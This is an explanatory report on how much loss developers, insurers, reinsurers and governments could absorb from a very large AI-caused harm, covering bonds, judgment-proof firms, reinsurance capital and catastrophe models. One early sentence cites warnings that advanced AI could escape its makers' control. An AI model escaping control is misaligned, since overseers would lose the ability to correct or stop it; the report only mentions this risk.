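# How much loss insurers, companies and governments can absorb, compared with civilization-scale harm

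## What it means to absorb a loss

Loss-absorbing capacity is the amount of money that a company, an insurer or a government can lose and still pay the rest of what it owes. It limits every legal arrangement that uses money to deal with harm. A court can order damages and a regulator can demand a bond, but the injured party collects only what somebody is able to pay after the harm has happened. This limit hardly matters for a car crash, because the insurer can easily absorb the loss, but it may matter a great deal for artificial intelligence. Trout notes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that both experts and the industry warn that advanced AI systems could enable bioterrorism, set off financial meltdowns or escape their makers' control.

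A bond, as the term is used here, is money (or a guarantee of money) that an injured party can claim if someone breaks a stated duty. It is different from the bonds that companies and governments sell to borrow money. Suppose an AI developer had to post a bond against the harm its systems might do, or the operator of an AI agent (a program that makes payments or changes databases on someone's behalf) had to post one against the agent's mistakes. How large a bond could anyone fund?

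Researchers have already built working schemes to cover small harms. In one, described in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026), the provider of an email assistant might promise that the assistant will email only approved addresses. The provider deposits a reserve in escrow, an account that releases money only on agreed conditions. In the paper's example, the reserve is 1 ether (a cryptocurrency) and each proven violation pays 0.1 ether. Ten violations would empty the reserve, and the eleventh claimant would have to wait until the provider added more.

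*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a stricter system, which lets an agent act only if the locked bond covers the largest possible payout for that action plus all claims still open. The scheme excludes data leaks, irreversible transfers and effects in the physical world because nobody can credibly state the maximum damage in advance. A bond can fully cover a harm with a known maximum, but most of the AI harms that worry people most don't have one.

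### The path of a $3 billion claim

Suppose a court orders an AI developer to pay $3 billion to people its system harmed. The figures in this example are invented.

The developer owns assets worth $5 billion and owes its lenders $4.2 billion. The $800 million difference is its *capital*, which insurers often call surplus. Capital is what a company owns minus what it already expects to owe, and it absorbs unexpected losses. This judgment is nearly four times the developer's capital, so the developer is *insolvent*, meaning it cannot pay all its debts. If the lenders hold security over the assets, as a bank does over a mortgaged house, they are paid first. They take their $4.2 billion and the victims get the remaining $800 million, which leaves $2.2 billion of the judgment unpaid.

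The developer also bought liability insurance with a *limit* of $500 million, the most the policy will pay, however large the loss. The insurer pays the full $500 million, and $1.7 billion of the loss remains.

*Reinsurance* is insurance that insurers buy for themselves, so that no single firm has to bear a large loss alone. Here the reinsurers reimburse the insurer for $400 million of its $500 million. The victims receive no more as a result, and the unpaid sum stays at $1.7 billion. Reinsurance may be the reason the insurer could offer such a high limit, but adding the reinsurers' $400 million to the policy's $500 million counts the same money twice. The insurer owes the victims the full $500 million whether or not its reinsurers pay. If they defaulted and the insurer had only $300 million of capital, it would fail too, and the victims would have to compete with its other policyholders.

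The government pays next if it has promised a *backstop*, which covers losses above what private insurers pay. If it pays up to $700 million, the victims bear the remaining $1 billion.

| Step | Amount paid to victims | Still unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own capital | $800 million | $2.2 billion |
| Insurance, up to the limit | $500 million | $1.7 billion |
| Reinsurance (repays the insurer) | nothing extra | $1.7 billion |
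| Government backstop | $700 million | $1.0 billion |
| Victims | bear the rest | |

Real contracts can put these steps in a different order, and the insurer often pays early, after a small deductible. This affects who pays first more than it affects the total.

Lawyers call a company in the developer's position judgment-proof. Trout, who works for an AI insurance start-up, expects a large enough catastrophe to make AI companies judgment-proof, leaving victims or taxpayers to cover what the companies cannot. The term also describes an incentive problem. The developer's owners lose the same $800 million in a $3 billion disaster as in a $300 billion one, so the threat of damages gives them no financial reason to guard harder against the larger disaster.

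This result depends heavily on the assumption that the lenders are repaid first. If their loans were unsecured, they would share the $5 billion with the victims in proportion to what each group is owed. The victims, with $2.5 billion outstanding after the insurance, would then collect about $1.9 billion from the company instead of $800 million, and the lenders would lose about $1.1 billion. The total loss from the disaster would be the same, but more of it would fall on people who chose to lend to the company.

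### Could anyone fund a $3 billion bond?

A bond would avoid some of this trouble, because the money would be in place before the harm. A company can lock up its own cash or pay a *surety*, usually an insurance company, to guarantee the payment. The surety estimates the risk and charges a premium. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares such arrangements across industries, from performance bonds in construction to clearinghouses in financial markets. Each arrangement moves the remaining risk to a particular party but doesn't eliminate the risk of failure.

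For a bond that protects the US government, a surety may take on no more than 10 percent of its own capital and surplus, a rule that the Treasury reviewed in the Federal Register (2022). Under *Department Circular 570* (2026), a surety may write a larger bond only if it protects the excess, for example by sharing it with other insurers. The U.S. Treasury's *List of Certified Companies* (2024) gives limits of $21.9 billion for National Indemnity, $1.9 billion for Liberty Mutual Insurance Company, $1.8 billion for Nationwide Mutual and $753,000 for American Surety Company. On paper, then, National Indemnity could write a $3 billion bond alone, and Liberty Mutual and Nationwide could split one.

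But companies may be unwilling to take on nearly as much as they are permitted to. The best record of what they have managed in practice comes from appeal bonds, which a losing defendant posts to guarantee that it will pay if its appeal fails. Jacobson and Putterman (2024), in *Trump's $454 million bond for New York fraud case is not unprecedented*, list bonds of $1.3 billion for the software company SAP in 2011, $1 billion for Samsung and $1.5 billion for the chipmaker Marvell in 2014, and $1 billion for Cox Communications in 2021. A $3 billion bond would be twice the largest of these.

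They also report that a defendant typically backs such a bond with cash and other assets worth 110 percent of the judgment. On those terms, the hypothetical developer would need $3.3 billion of unpledged assets, but it has $800 million. A fully collateralized bond secures the company's existing money for claimants without adding to it.

### Where the term comes from

The phrase "loss-absorbing capacity" comes from banking. In the 2008 crisis, governments used public money to rescue failing banks, and regulators afterwards wanted the banks' own investors to take the losses next time. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, set a standard for this in its *Total Loss-Absorbing Capacity (TLAC) Principles and Term Sheet* (2015), which applies to banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system. Each must have enough loss-absorbing capacity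 to take its losses and rebuild its capital without putting public money at risk.

Some debt counts toward the requirement alongside capital, which applies the point about lenders from the $3 billion example. According to the FSB, the qualifying claims should in principle be stable and long-term, and investors should have no right to repayment on demand or at short notice. Otherwise, investors could withdraw their money before it absorbed any losses.

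The European Union applies a comparable test to insurers. Its *Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), known as Solvency II, requires each insurer to hold capital that should cover its unexpected losses over one year with 99.5 percent confidence, which loosely means the insurer should survive 199 years out of 200.

Frezal (2017), in *Insurance Regulation*, objects that nobody can measure a 200-year risk well, because 200 years ago Europe was just emerging from the Napoleonic Wars and almost everything insurers now cover has changed since. A more important limitation for catastrophes is that the test sets a threshold and ignores how far a loss exceeds it. It treats a loss slightly over the threshold the same as one a thousand times larger. An insurer can therefore pass in good faith while holding no capital against a civilization-scale disaster.

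### Headline figures and usable capacity

Published totals for pools of money, such as an industry's capital, a company's stock-market value or a country's wealth, are easy to find. Such a total is a *headline figure*, and the part of it that could pay for a given disaster is the *usable capacity*. The difference between the two depends on the answers to three questions.

1. Can claimants legally reach the money?
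2. Is it free of other promises?
3. Does it keep its value in the disaster?

Contracts can settle the first question before any harm occurs. Hua and colleagues note in their work on agent insurance that OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms from 2025 cap their liability to customers at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. A business customer whose claim is subject to the cap cannot collect more, however much money the company has. Answering the second question reduced the hypothetical developer's $5 billion to $800 million. On the third question, a 16 percent fall in the value of the assets would wipe out that remainder. An AI company's shares, chips and data centers seem especially likely to lose value in an AI disaster.

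European insurance law addresses questions similar to the first two. An insurer's capital counts as top-tier only if it is available to absorb losses at any time and, in a winding-up, its holders are repaid only after policyholders have been paid in full. Supervisors must also consider whether the capital is free of encumbrances, meaning other parties' claims on it. The law covers the third question less fully. Insurers value their assets at the price that informed and willing parties would agree on, and a disaster can change that price overnight. The capital requirement allows for falling markets, but only up to the same 1-in-200 level.

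Two court cases show how far the headline figure can exceed the usable one. In early 2024 Donald Trump had to secure a New York fraud judgment of about $454 million. Forbes had estimated his net worth at $2.6 billion, almost six times as much. His lawyers said he approached 30 companies through four brokers, and none would issue the bond or accept real estate as collateral. A former prosecutor quoted by Jacobson and Putterman said this was because large estates and golf courses are very hard to value. The Hill reported that his lawyers also argued that many sureties refuse to write any single bond above $100 million. They were arguing for relief, however, and the billion-dollar bonds show that the market can go well beyond that amount.

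In 1985, a Texas jury found that the oil company Texaco had wrongly interfered with a deal by its rival Pennzoil to buy into Getty Oil. With interest and costs, Texaco owed Pennzoil $11.12 billion. Texas law required Texaco to post a bond for more than the full amount if it wanted to delay collection while it appealed. Texaco asked a federal court for help, and in *Texaco, Inc. v. Pennzoil Co* (1986), Judge Brieant called a bond above $12 billion "absurd". The stock market had valued all of Texaco at about $9.5 billion before the judgment. Pennzoil's side put the true value of Texaco's assets at $23 billion to $37 billion, apparently enough to cover the debt two or three times over. Brieant answered that even then Texaco could not pay without reorganizing or liquidating, because other creditors had claims on the same assets.

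Texaco was then the third-largest oil company in the United States. Instead of the full bond, it posted a little over $1 billion of stock in its Canadian subsidiary, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Texaco Posts Pennzoil Suit Appeal Bond*. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned Brieant's order in 1987 on other grounds, but it agreed with him that the full bond would have exceeded $13 billion and that Texaco clearly could not have posted it. The dispute ended in a settlement, after Texaco filed what The Texas Lawbook describes as the largest corporate bankruptcy in the world up to then.

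### Orders of magnitude

Comparisons between pools of money and very large disasters involve numbers so far apart that ordinary percentages stop being helpful. An *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten. Two orders are a factor of a hundred and three are a factor of a thousand. For amounts that are not round multiples, the number of orders is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio:

$$\text{gap in orders} = \log_{10}\left(\frac{\text{loss}}{\text{money available}}\right)$$

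In the invented claim, the developer, its insurer and the government together paid $2 billion. If the harm had been $3 trillion instead of $3 billion, it would have been 1,500 times what they paid, a gap of about 3.2 orders of magnitude. If every payer had paid twice as much, they would have covered the $3 billion claim in full, but the $3 trillion harm would still have been 750 times what they paid, a gap of about 2.9 orders of magnitude.

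Whether a disputed valuation matters depends on the size of the loss. The two sides' estimates of Texaco's value, $9.5 billion and as much as $37 billion, differed by a factor of four, or about 0.6 of an order of magnitude. That difference mattered for an $11 billion judgment, which only the higher estimate would cover. Against a loss of $3 trillion, even the higher estimate would leave almost 99 percent unpaid.

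## Insurers' and reinsurers' capital

Insurers are the obvious source of money to pay for a very large AI harm, since their business is covering other people's losses. Reinsurers, which insure the insurers, had a record $800 billion of capital worldwide in mid-2026, according to figures from the insurance broker Aon that Jimenez-Sanchez reported in *Record $800bn reinsurance capital offers insurers growth opportunities heading into 1.1* (2026). That is about 70 times what Texaco owed Pennzoil. But only part of this money could go toward any one disaster, and some insurers would fail and leave claims unpaid long before losses came close to the total.

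### What the published totals count

Aon's total consists of about $655 billion of reinsurers' own capital, or equity, and $144.5 billion of *alternative capital*, which outside investors place directly behind insurance risks without buying shares in a reinsurer. The best-known form is the catastrophe bond. Investors put money into a collateral account. If a specified disaster strikes, the insurer that arranged the bond keeps some or all of the money. Otherwise, the investors get it back with interest. Investors can also fund a share of one reinsurer's policies through a vehicle called a sidecar and take the same share of the profits and losses.

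Alternative capital totaled $121 billion in June 2025, including $54 billion in catastrophe bonds and $17 billion in sidecars, according to Aon's *Snapshot Guide of the Reinsurance Renewal* (2025). In *A Re-examination of the U.S. Insurance Market's Capacity to Pay Catastrophe Losses*, Dionne and Desjardins (2022) say alternative capital also includes reinsurance contracts that an investor backs with collateral and contracts that pay when the whole industry's losses exceed a set amount.

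Gallagher Re (2026), a rival broker, put "dedicated" capital at only $688 billion on the same date, made up of $541 billion of traditional capital and $147 billion of alternative capital. The two brokers' figures for alternative capital are nearly the same, even though Gallagher Re excludes capital backing life, accident, health and mortgage risks. Almost all of the difference is therefore in traditional capital, where Aon counts about $115 billion more.

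The word "dedicated" probably explains most of this. Many reinsurers also sell insurance directly to businesses, and a figure for dedicated capital should leave out the equity that backs that insurance. Aon draws on company accounts, and its head of market analysis describes the two components as traditional equity and third-party capital, according to Wells (2026) in *Aon sees 'more flexible' reinsurance market in 2027 as capital hits $800bn*.

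In a third estimate, the rating agency AM Best and the broker Guy Carpenter put dedicated reinsurance capital at $663 billion at the end of 2025, close to Gallagher Re's figure. Of that, $540 billion was traditional capital, and they expect the total to reach $705 billion by the end of 2026 (Reinsurance News, 2026). In *Momentum remains for dedicated reinsurance capital beyond market peak*, an AM Best analyst describes reinsurers moving a growing share of their business into direct and specialty insurance. If that continues, their reported equity will become a less accurate measure of the capital behind reinsurance.

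Insurers that sell to the public hold more capital than reinsurers do. Desjardins and Dionne (2025), in *A re-examination of the US insurance market capacity to pay catastrophe losses*, used regulatory filings to calculate that 1,753 US property and casualty insurers held a total of $1.231 trillion of capital at the end of 2023. (Property insurance pays for damage to the policyholder's own property, and casualty insurance mainly pays for harm the policyholder does to others.)

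One company held $225.6 billion of this capital, or 18 percent. The company was probably National Indemnity, whose Treasury limit on a single bond implies capital of about $219 billion.

Adding Aon's $800 billion to the American $1.231 trillion gives about $2 trillion, which is reliable only as an order of magnitude. The sum counts some equity twice, because National Indemnity is a large reinsurer as well as a US insurer, and several other reinsurance groups own American insurance companies. It also leaves out the direct insurers of every other country, and the two figures are two and a half years apart.

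### Why one disaster cannot draw on the whole

A reinsurer might use the same equity to back life insurance in Japan, medical liability in Ohio and hurricane cover in Florida. If a hurricane used up all of that equity, none would be left for the reinsurer's other customers, who would need the money just as much as the hurricane's victims. In 2023, the ordinary claims of US property and casualty insurers were $633 billion after reinsurance, about half of their capital. Premiums normally pay for these claims, but capital has to cover the shortfall when premiums are too low.

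Insurers fail often, and usually without a disaster. Dionne and Desjardins cite an AM Best database of more than 1,000 US insurers that have failed since 1969. Natural disasters caused only 7 percent of the failures. The most common cause was inadequate *reserves*, the amounts insurers set aside for claims they have not yet paid. Reserves for liability insurance are especially hard to estimate because lawsuits can take years. S&P Global Ratings' *Global Reinsurance Sector View 2026* (2026) says that the rising cost of US lawsuits has already led many reinsurers to add to their reserves, and that more surprises are likely.

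Rating agencies try to measure how much capital reinsurers have to spare. AM Best estimated that traditional reinsurers were using 77 percent of their capital at the end of 2025, down from 85 percent a year earlier, according to Asia Insurance Review's *Reinsurance capital to hit new record US$705bn later this year* (2026). On a total of $540 billion, that would leave about $124 billion spare. S&P applies a stricter standard to a group of 20 reinsurers, including Munich Re, Swiss Re and Lloyd's of London, and found that they held 11 percent more capital than they needed to pass its most severe test. The same proportion of $540 billion would be a little under $60 billion. The two agencies define required capital differently, so these figures are rough, but both are far below $800 billion.

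Insurers and reinsurers with spare capital still pay only what their contracts promise. Reinsurers often cover a layer of an insurer's losses, which starts at an *attachment point* and stops at a limit. Suppose a contract covers the part of an insurer's loss between $500 million and $800 million (invented figures). The reinsurer pays nothing if the loss is $400 million and $200 million if it is $700 million. It pays $300 million for any loss of $800 million or more, even one of $80 billion.

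These contract limits can add up to much less than the reinsurers' capital. Dionne and Desjardins cite a Swiss Re study from the 1990s, which estimated that the limits of all such catastrophe contracts worldwide totaled $53 billion in 1997. Swiss Re expected reinsurers to pay only 39 percent of the losses from a once-in-a-century US disaster, such as a $56 billion hurricane.

Since 2023 reinsurers have insisted on higher attachment points, which leaves more of the smaller disasters to insurers. S&P Global Ratings' *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control* (2026) puts the 20 reinsurers' share of the world's insured catastrophe losses at 13.5 percent in 2025, below S&P's long-term estimate of 20 percent. (An *insured loss* is the part of a disaster's cost that insurers must pay.) According to Asia Insurance Post, Guy Carpenter used a different group of companies and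 put reinsurers' share at 11 percent in 2025, down from 20 percent before 2023.

However, the same 20 reinsurers bore about 22 percent of the losses from that year's California wildfires. A single large disaster pushes many insurers at once past the level of losses at which their reinsurance starts to pay, while a long run of hailstorms may not. So reinsurers would probably bear more than their usual share of an extreme event, at least until losses reached the limits of their contracts.

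#### Budgets, profits and capital

The first stage of reinsurers' planning for catastrophes is the *catastrophe budget*, the amount they expect to pay in a normal year and charge for in their premiums. The 20 reinsurers S&P tracks have budgeted about $21 billion for natural catastrophes in 2026. If they bear 15 to 20 percent of the industry's insured losses, the budget covers their share until those losses reach $105 billion to $140 billion. They paid less than they budgeted in each of the last three years. In 2025, they budgeted about $21.5 billion and paid about $14.5 billion.

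Losses beyond the catastrophe budget reduce profits. S&P Global Ratings forecasts that the group will make $51 billion in pre-tax profit in 2026 if catastrophe losses stay within the budget. It also gives a buffer of $73 billion before losses start to reduce capital, which appears to be the sum of the profit and the budget. If the group bore 20 percent of industry losses, it would use up this buffer when those losses reached about $365 billion. S&P is confident that the sector could withstand losses above $300 billion and still pass the agency's strictest capital test.

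Losses reduce capital only after that, and reinsurers limit how much of it they risk. S&P compares each reinsurer's capital with its modeled losses in a year so bad that one like it, or worse, would be expected only once in 250 years. On average, the 20 reinsurers would lose 21 percent of their capital in such a year, after passing on about half of the risk to other reinsurers and to investors (*retrocession*). If the same percentage applied to all of the $541 billion of traditional capital that Gallagher Re reports, reinsurers would have about $114 billion of their own capital at risk in natural catastrophes.

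That is a planned loss, and a disaster could cause a larger one. A reinsurer whose models were wrong would still owe everything its contracts promised, even if that was more of its capital than it had meant to risk. But the figure is a better guide than $800 billion to what reinsurers have agreed to lose.

Reinsurers also pay out capital they don't need. S&P's 20 reinsurers made more than $50 billion of net income in 2025 and returned more than $20 billion to shareholders in dividends and share buybacks. This makes sense for shareholders, who would earn little on idle money, but it means that a long run of years with few large losses adds less to the industry's capital than reinsurers' profits alone would suggest.

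Alternative capital is already in collateral accounts, so a claimant need not worry that a reinsurer will fail. But each contract covers only the disasters it names. A bond that covers Florida hurricanes pays nothing for an earthquake in Tokyo or a faulty software update, so no one event could use all $144.5 billion. Nobody knows whether investors would replace the money after a very large loss, which Dionne and Desjardins raise as an open question about the market's long-run commitment.

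### How much of a loss insurers would pay

*Can Insurers Pay for the "Big One"?*, by Cummins, Doherty and Lo, examines how much of a catastrophe US insurers could pay for, given that the losses would fall unevenly among them. Hurricane Andrew and the Northridge earthquake prompted the study, which the three economists circulated as a working paper in 1999 and published in 2002. The "big one" is a hurricane or earthquake that costs insurers about $100 billion.

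Their measure starts from the fact that no insurer has to pay another's claims. Each company pays its own share of the loss or everything it has, whichever is smaller. The industry's payment is the sum:

$$\text{industry payment} = \sum_{\text{insurers}} \min(\text{insurer's share of the loss},\ \text{insurer's resources})$$

An insurer's resources are its capital plus the premiums it has collected to pay expected claims.

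Suppose three insurers each have resources of 50, and a disaster causes insured losses of 90. If the losses fall evenly, each insurer owes 30 and they pay the full 90. If the losses fall 80, 5 and 5, the first insurer pays 50 and fails, while the others pay 5 each. The industry then pays 60 and leaves 30 unpaid, because the two surviving insurers, which still have 90 between them, owe nothing to the first insurer's customers.

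| Insurer | Resources | Even loss | Paid | Uneven loss | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 30 | 30 | 80 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 30 | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 150 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 60 |

Reinsurance can fix this if the companies arrange it beforehand. If A had agreed to pass 20 of its losses to B and another 20 to C, the three companies would owe 40, 25 and 25, and would pay in full. But with a loss of 450, they could pay at most 150, no matter how they had shared the risk.

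The economist Karl Borch showed in 1962 that, if trading risks cost nothing, every insurer would end up with a fixed proportion of the whole industry's losses. The industry would then behave like a single company, paying every claim in full until its money ran out. In reality, trading risks is expensive, so insurers keep many risks that they could in principle share. Cummins and his colleagues estimated that, over the ten years before their study, reinsurance had cost on average 65 percent more than the losses it was expected to cover.

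#### From the example to the whole industry

Nobody can know in advance which companies a future disaster will hit, so the economists had to estimate it. They used 15 years of insurers' accounts, from 1983 to 1997, to work out each insurer's average yearly loss, how much that loss varied, and how closely it moved with the industry's total. They assumed that losses follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. For a total industry loss of *L*, the loss of insurer *i* then has this average and variance:

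$$\mu_{i|L} = \mu_i + \rho_i \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_L}(L - \mu_L), \qquad \sigma^2_{i|L} = \sigma_i^2 (1 - \rho_i^2)$$

Here *μ* is the average loss, *σ* is the standard deviation of losses (a measure of how much they vary) and *ρ* is the correlation between the insurer's losses and the industry's. The subscript *L* refers to the industry and *i* to the insurer. The first formula gives the insurer's expected loss in a year when the industry loses *L*. The second describes how uncertain the insurer's loss still is in such a year.

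If the correlation is 1, each insurer bears a predictable share of any disaster, as in Borch's ideal. If it is lower, some insurers lose much more than expected, while others lose less and keep capital they don't need. In the model, each insurer pays its full loss or, if the loss exceeds its resources, everything it has. The model averages this payment over all the losses the insurer might suffer, then adds up the averages for all insurers to get the total expected payment.

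In 1997, the industry had about $371 billion of capital, so a $100 billion disaster would have cost it a little over a quarter of that. Cummins and colleagues estimated that it would pay at least 92.8 percent of the loss, leaving up to $7.2 billion unpaid. According to Dionne and Desjardins's account of the study, 136 insurers would have become insolvent. If every corporate group used all its resources to rescue its own subsidiaries, the industry would pay 96.4 percent and 30 groups would fail. If the disaster were a Florida hurricane, the insurers doing business there would pay at least 89.7 percent.

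The results depended heavily on how much capital insurers had. With the capital it held in 1991, before Hurricane Andrew, the industry could have paid at least 79.6 percent of a $100 billion loss, and 216 companies would have failed. Insurers had since rebuilt and added to their capital. The economists concluded that the remaining gap did not justify a federal reinsurance program, but they expected a $100 billion disaster to disrupt the market and raise the price of every kind of property and casualty insurance.

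#### What has changed since 1997

Dionne and Desjardins repeated the exercise with data up to 2020, and then Desjardins and Dionne extended it to 2023. They used ten years of accounts for each estimate and removed the long-term growth in losses, since insurers can see that growth coming. This table gives the percentage of a catastrophe that US property and casualty insurers could pay, treating each company separately:

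| Size of catastrophe | 1997 | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 93.3% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| $200 billion | 81.3% | 97.7% | 98.2% |
| $300 billion | 70.9% | 94.1% | 95.8% |
| $400 billion | 62.2% | 88.5% | 92.7% |
| $500 billion | not estimated | 82.7% | 89.6% |
| $600 billion | not estimated | 77.1% | 86.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from growth in the industry and in prices. A $100 billion loss was 27 percent of the insurers' capital in 1997. In 2023, 27 percent of their capital was about $330 billion, and by interpolation from the table, they could have paid about 95 percent of a loss that size. So relative to its size, the industry was only slightly better able to pay for a catastrophe in 2023 than in 1997.

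The percentages also make the decline look less steep than it is. In 2023, insurers would have left about $13 billion of a $300 billion catastrophe unpaid, but about $81 billion of one twice as large, more than six times as much. If the loss had grown from $500 billion to $600 billion, they would have paid only about $71 billion of the extra $100 billion, even though $600 billion was less than half of their $1.231 trillion of capital.

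Capital has also become more concentrated. The largest company held about 10 percent of the industry's capital in 1997 and 18 percent in 2023. Its capital can pay for a disaster's losses only to the extent that its own policies or the reinsurance it has sold cover them.

These estimates may be less reliable for a catastrophe much larger than a hurricane or very different from one. The researchers measured losses after reinsurance, so they did not directly test whether reinsurers could pay their share. The correlations come from years without anything close to a $600 billion catastrophe. An AI system that caused losses through thousands of unrelated businesses might spread them more evenly among insurers than a hurricane does, and insurers could then pay more. If most of the claims fell on one developer's liability insurers, the result would resemble the 80, 5 and 5 example.

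### Modeled disaster years

Insurers can't learn much about rare disasters from their own accounts, so they also use computer models. The data company Verisk publishes results from a model that covers more than 120 countries and regions. The model simulates 100,000 possible years, each with its own hurricanes, earthquakes, thunderstorms, winter storms, floods and wildfires, and calculates what insurers would owe for damaged property in each year. It includes the rise in labor and material prices when many people rebuild at once after a disaster.

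In Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026), the average modeled insured loss is $171 billion a year. Losses reach $309 billion or more in one year out of 20, $477 billion or more in one out of 100, and $606 billion or more in one out of 250. Verisk (2026) points out that these are totals for all the disasters in a year, not the cost of a single event. The chance of at least one year with losses of $606 billion or more in a decade is about 4 percent.

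In *Wildfires, storms, floods contribute to record 92% of global insured losses*, Swiss Re Institute, the reinsurer's research arm, expects insured losses of $148 billion in 2026 if they return to their long-term trend, and about $320 billion in what it calls a peak-loss scenario. Verisk's estimates imply that a year that bad would happen slightly less than once in 20 years. The peak-loss figure is close to the $300 billion of losses that S&P is confident the sector could withstand. The industry has therefore prepared for Swiss Re's peak, but that peak is fairly mild compared with the worst years in Verisk's model.

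Verisk's one-in-250-year loss is nearly twice as large, at $606 billion. If S&P's 20 reinsurers bore 20 percent of it, they would owe about $121 billion. Their budget and profits would cover $73 billion, and the other $48 billion or so would come from capital. S&P expects 19 of the 20 to keep their current scores for capital and earnings even after a one-in-250 loss, so this would hurt the sector but not come close to bankrupting it.

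Modeled losses have grown faster than reinsurers' capital, though. Between 2021 and 2026, Verisk's one-in-250 figure rose by 69 percent, from $359 billion to $606 billion. Aon's total for reinsurance capital rose by 19 percent, from $675 billion at the end of 2021 to $800 billion. Better models and the inclusion of more regions and hazards account for part of the increase in modeled losses, so the risk itself has probably grown by less than 69 percent. But Verisk estimates that the value of the property it models has grown by about 7 percent a year since 2021, which alone would have raised losses faster than reinsurers' capital grew.

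Insured losses are also only part of the damage. Verisk estimates that insurers cover about 38 percent of the world's economic losses from natural catastrophes. The share is about 53 percent in North America and 14 percent in Asia. After the March 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, insurers covered less than $100 million of about $12 billion in losses. Reinsurers had record capital that year, but most of the victims had no policy that covered their losses.

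### Supervisors' stress tests

Government supervisors also run their own tests, asking insurers how they would fare in an invented crisis. In 2025 Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, tested 11 large life insurers against a deep global recession with falling interest rates and sharp drops in share and property prices. All 11 stayed above their minimum capital throughout, according to Reuters' *UK life insurers show resilience in Bank of England stress test*. The test was meant to measure how sensitive the insurers were to a severe but plausible shock. The Bank of England's *Life Insurance Stress Test* explains that firms could not pass or fail and that supervisors don't use the results to set capital requirements.

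In May 2026, the authority ran a different kind of test for general insurers, which cover property, liability and most other risks apart from life insurance. Insurers had to respond to a simulated crisis as it unfolded over three weeks, without knowing the whole scenario in advance. According to KPMG's *PRA Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test* (2026), the test combined cyber disruption, natural catastrophes and a market downturn, and no supervisor had run an exercise like it before. The authority planned to invite firms that together account for more than 80 percent of the market it regulates, according to the Bank of England's *Update on 2026 DyGIST*.

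This design resembles a possible AI disaster more closely than the natural-catastrophe models do, because insurers' claims rise while their investments lose value. According to S&P Global Ratings, more than 70 percent of reinsurers' investments in 2025 were in bonds and similar securities. S&P regards these investments as fairly safe, and most of the bonds have high credit ratings, but their prices can still fall.

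Reinsurers' own equity fell from $579 billion to $482 billion in 2022, a drop of 17 percent, according to Aon. Reinsurers still earned an average return on equity of 5.2 percent that year, so catastrophe claims cannot explain the fall. The main cause was probably the sharp rise in interest rates, which lowered the market price of the bonds they held. Equity recovered most of the loss the next year, rising to $562 billion, but a reinsurer that had needed to sell its bonds in 2022 to pay claims would have made the loss permanent.

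If a fall like that of 2022 came in the same year as a one-in-250 natural catastrophe, S&P's reinsurers would lose about 38 percent of their capital before counting that year's profits. The catastrophe alone would cost them 21 percent. The remaining 62 percent would be less than the 77 percent that AM Best's measure implies they were already using to support the promises they had made.

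## The largest losses insurers have paid

Insurers' payment history shows what they have actually managed to pay, while models and stress tests estimate what they could pay in a disaster that hasn't happened. Hurricane Katrina in 2005 was the costliest single event, and 2017, when three large hurricanes struck in quick succession, was the costliest year. The costliest long-running liability is asbestos, on which American insurers have been paying claims for more than three decades. People often confuse these records, but they show different things about what insurers can absorb.

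### Single events

Katrina cost insurers $105 billion in 2024 prices, according to Swiss Re's *Hurricane Katrina*. The total damage was more than $225 billion, so insurance covered a little under half of it. No other event comes close:

| Event | Insured loss | In prices of |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | $105 billion | 2024 |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | about $59 billion | 2024 |
| Hurricane Ian, 2022 | $50–65 billion | 2022 |
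| Los Angeles fires, 2025 | $40 billion | 2025 |
| Hurricane Andrew, 1992 | about $35 billion | 2024 |

The September 11 figure comes from *How 9/11 changed the insurance sector*, by City St George's, a London university. The range for Ian comes from Swiss Re's *Insured losses from natural catastrophes break through USD 100 billion threshold again*. Adjusting for inflation between 2022 and 2024 would raise Ian's range by about 7 percent, so either event could rank second.

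The position of September 11 also depends on which policies the ranking includes. Property damage made up only 30 percent of the insured loss, according to the Congressional Research Service (2013), while business interruption made up 33 percent and liability 23 percent. In an early Swiss Re ranking, reported by Claims Journal, the attacks cost just under $21 billion in 2005 prices and came behind Hurricane Andrew at $22 billion. Swiss Re's disaster totals still exclude liability and life insurance, so they would omit much of the cost of an AI disaster whose victims sued the developer.

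Estimates of Katrina's cost vary too. Swiss Re first expected insurers to pay $45 billion, and a list in Claims Journal (2011) gives $41.1 billion for property losses at the time. Without adjusting for inflation, Swiss Re's current figure would be about $65 billion. Claims probably grew as insurers and homeowners fought in court over whether wind or flood had caused the damage, and the estimates may also cover different policies. Swiss Re counts losses before deducting reinsurance payments, including those from government schemes, so some of the money may have been public.

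The Los Angeles fires were a much smaller loss but an unusually concentrated one. They destroyed more than 16,000 structures in neighborhoods where homeowners paid roughly $2 billion a year in premiums, according to Swiss Re Institute's *Natural catastrophes in 2025* (2026). In one month, insurers lost about 20 years of those premiums, or roughly $40 billion. *2026 Climate and catastrophe insight* (2026), published by PreventionWeb, gives a similar estimate of $41 billion.

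### What an old loss would cost today

The simplest way to update an old loss is to adjust it for inflation. Insurers lost $15.5 billion to Andrew in 1992, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2007), and US consumer prices have slightly more than doubled since then, which gives about $35 billion. (Insurance Business' *Catastrophe losses could reach new highs in peak disaster years* describes the $35 billion as being in 1992 prices, but this must be a mislabeling, since it is more than twice what insurers lost at the time.)

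This adjustment gives the cost of the same damage at today's prices. It ignores everything that people have built in the storm's path since. A fuller adjustment multiplies the original loss by several factors:

$$L_{\text{today}} = L_{\text{then}} \times P \times E \times V \times I$$

Here *P* is the rise in prices and *E* is the growth in *exposure*, the amount and real value of property at risk. *V* is the change in how easily that property is damaged, and *I* is the change in the share of damage that insurance covers. Adjusting for prices alone means setting *E*, *V* and *I* to 1.

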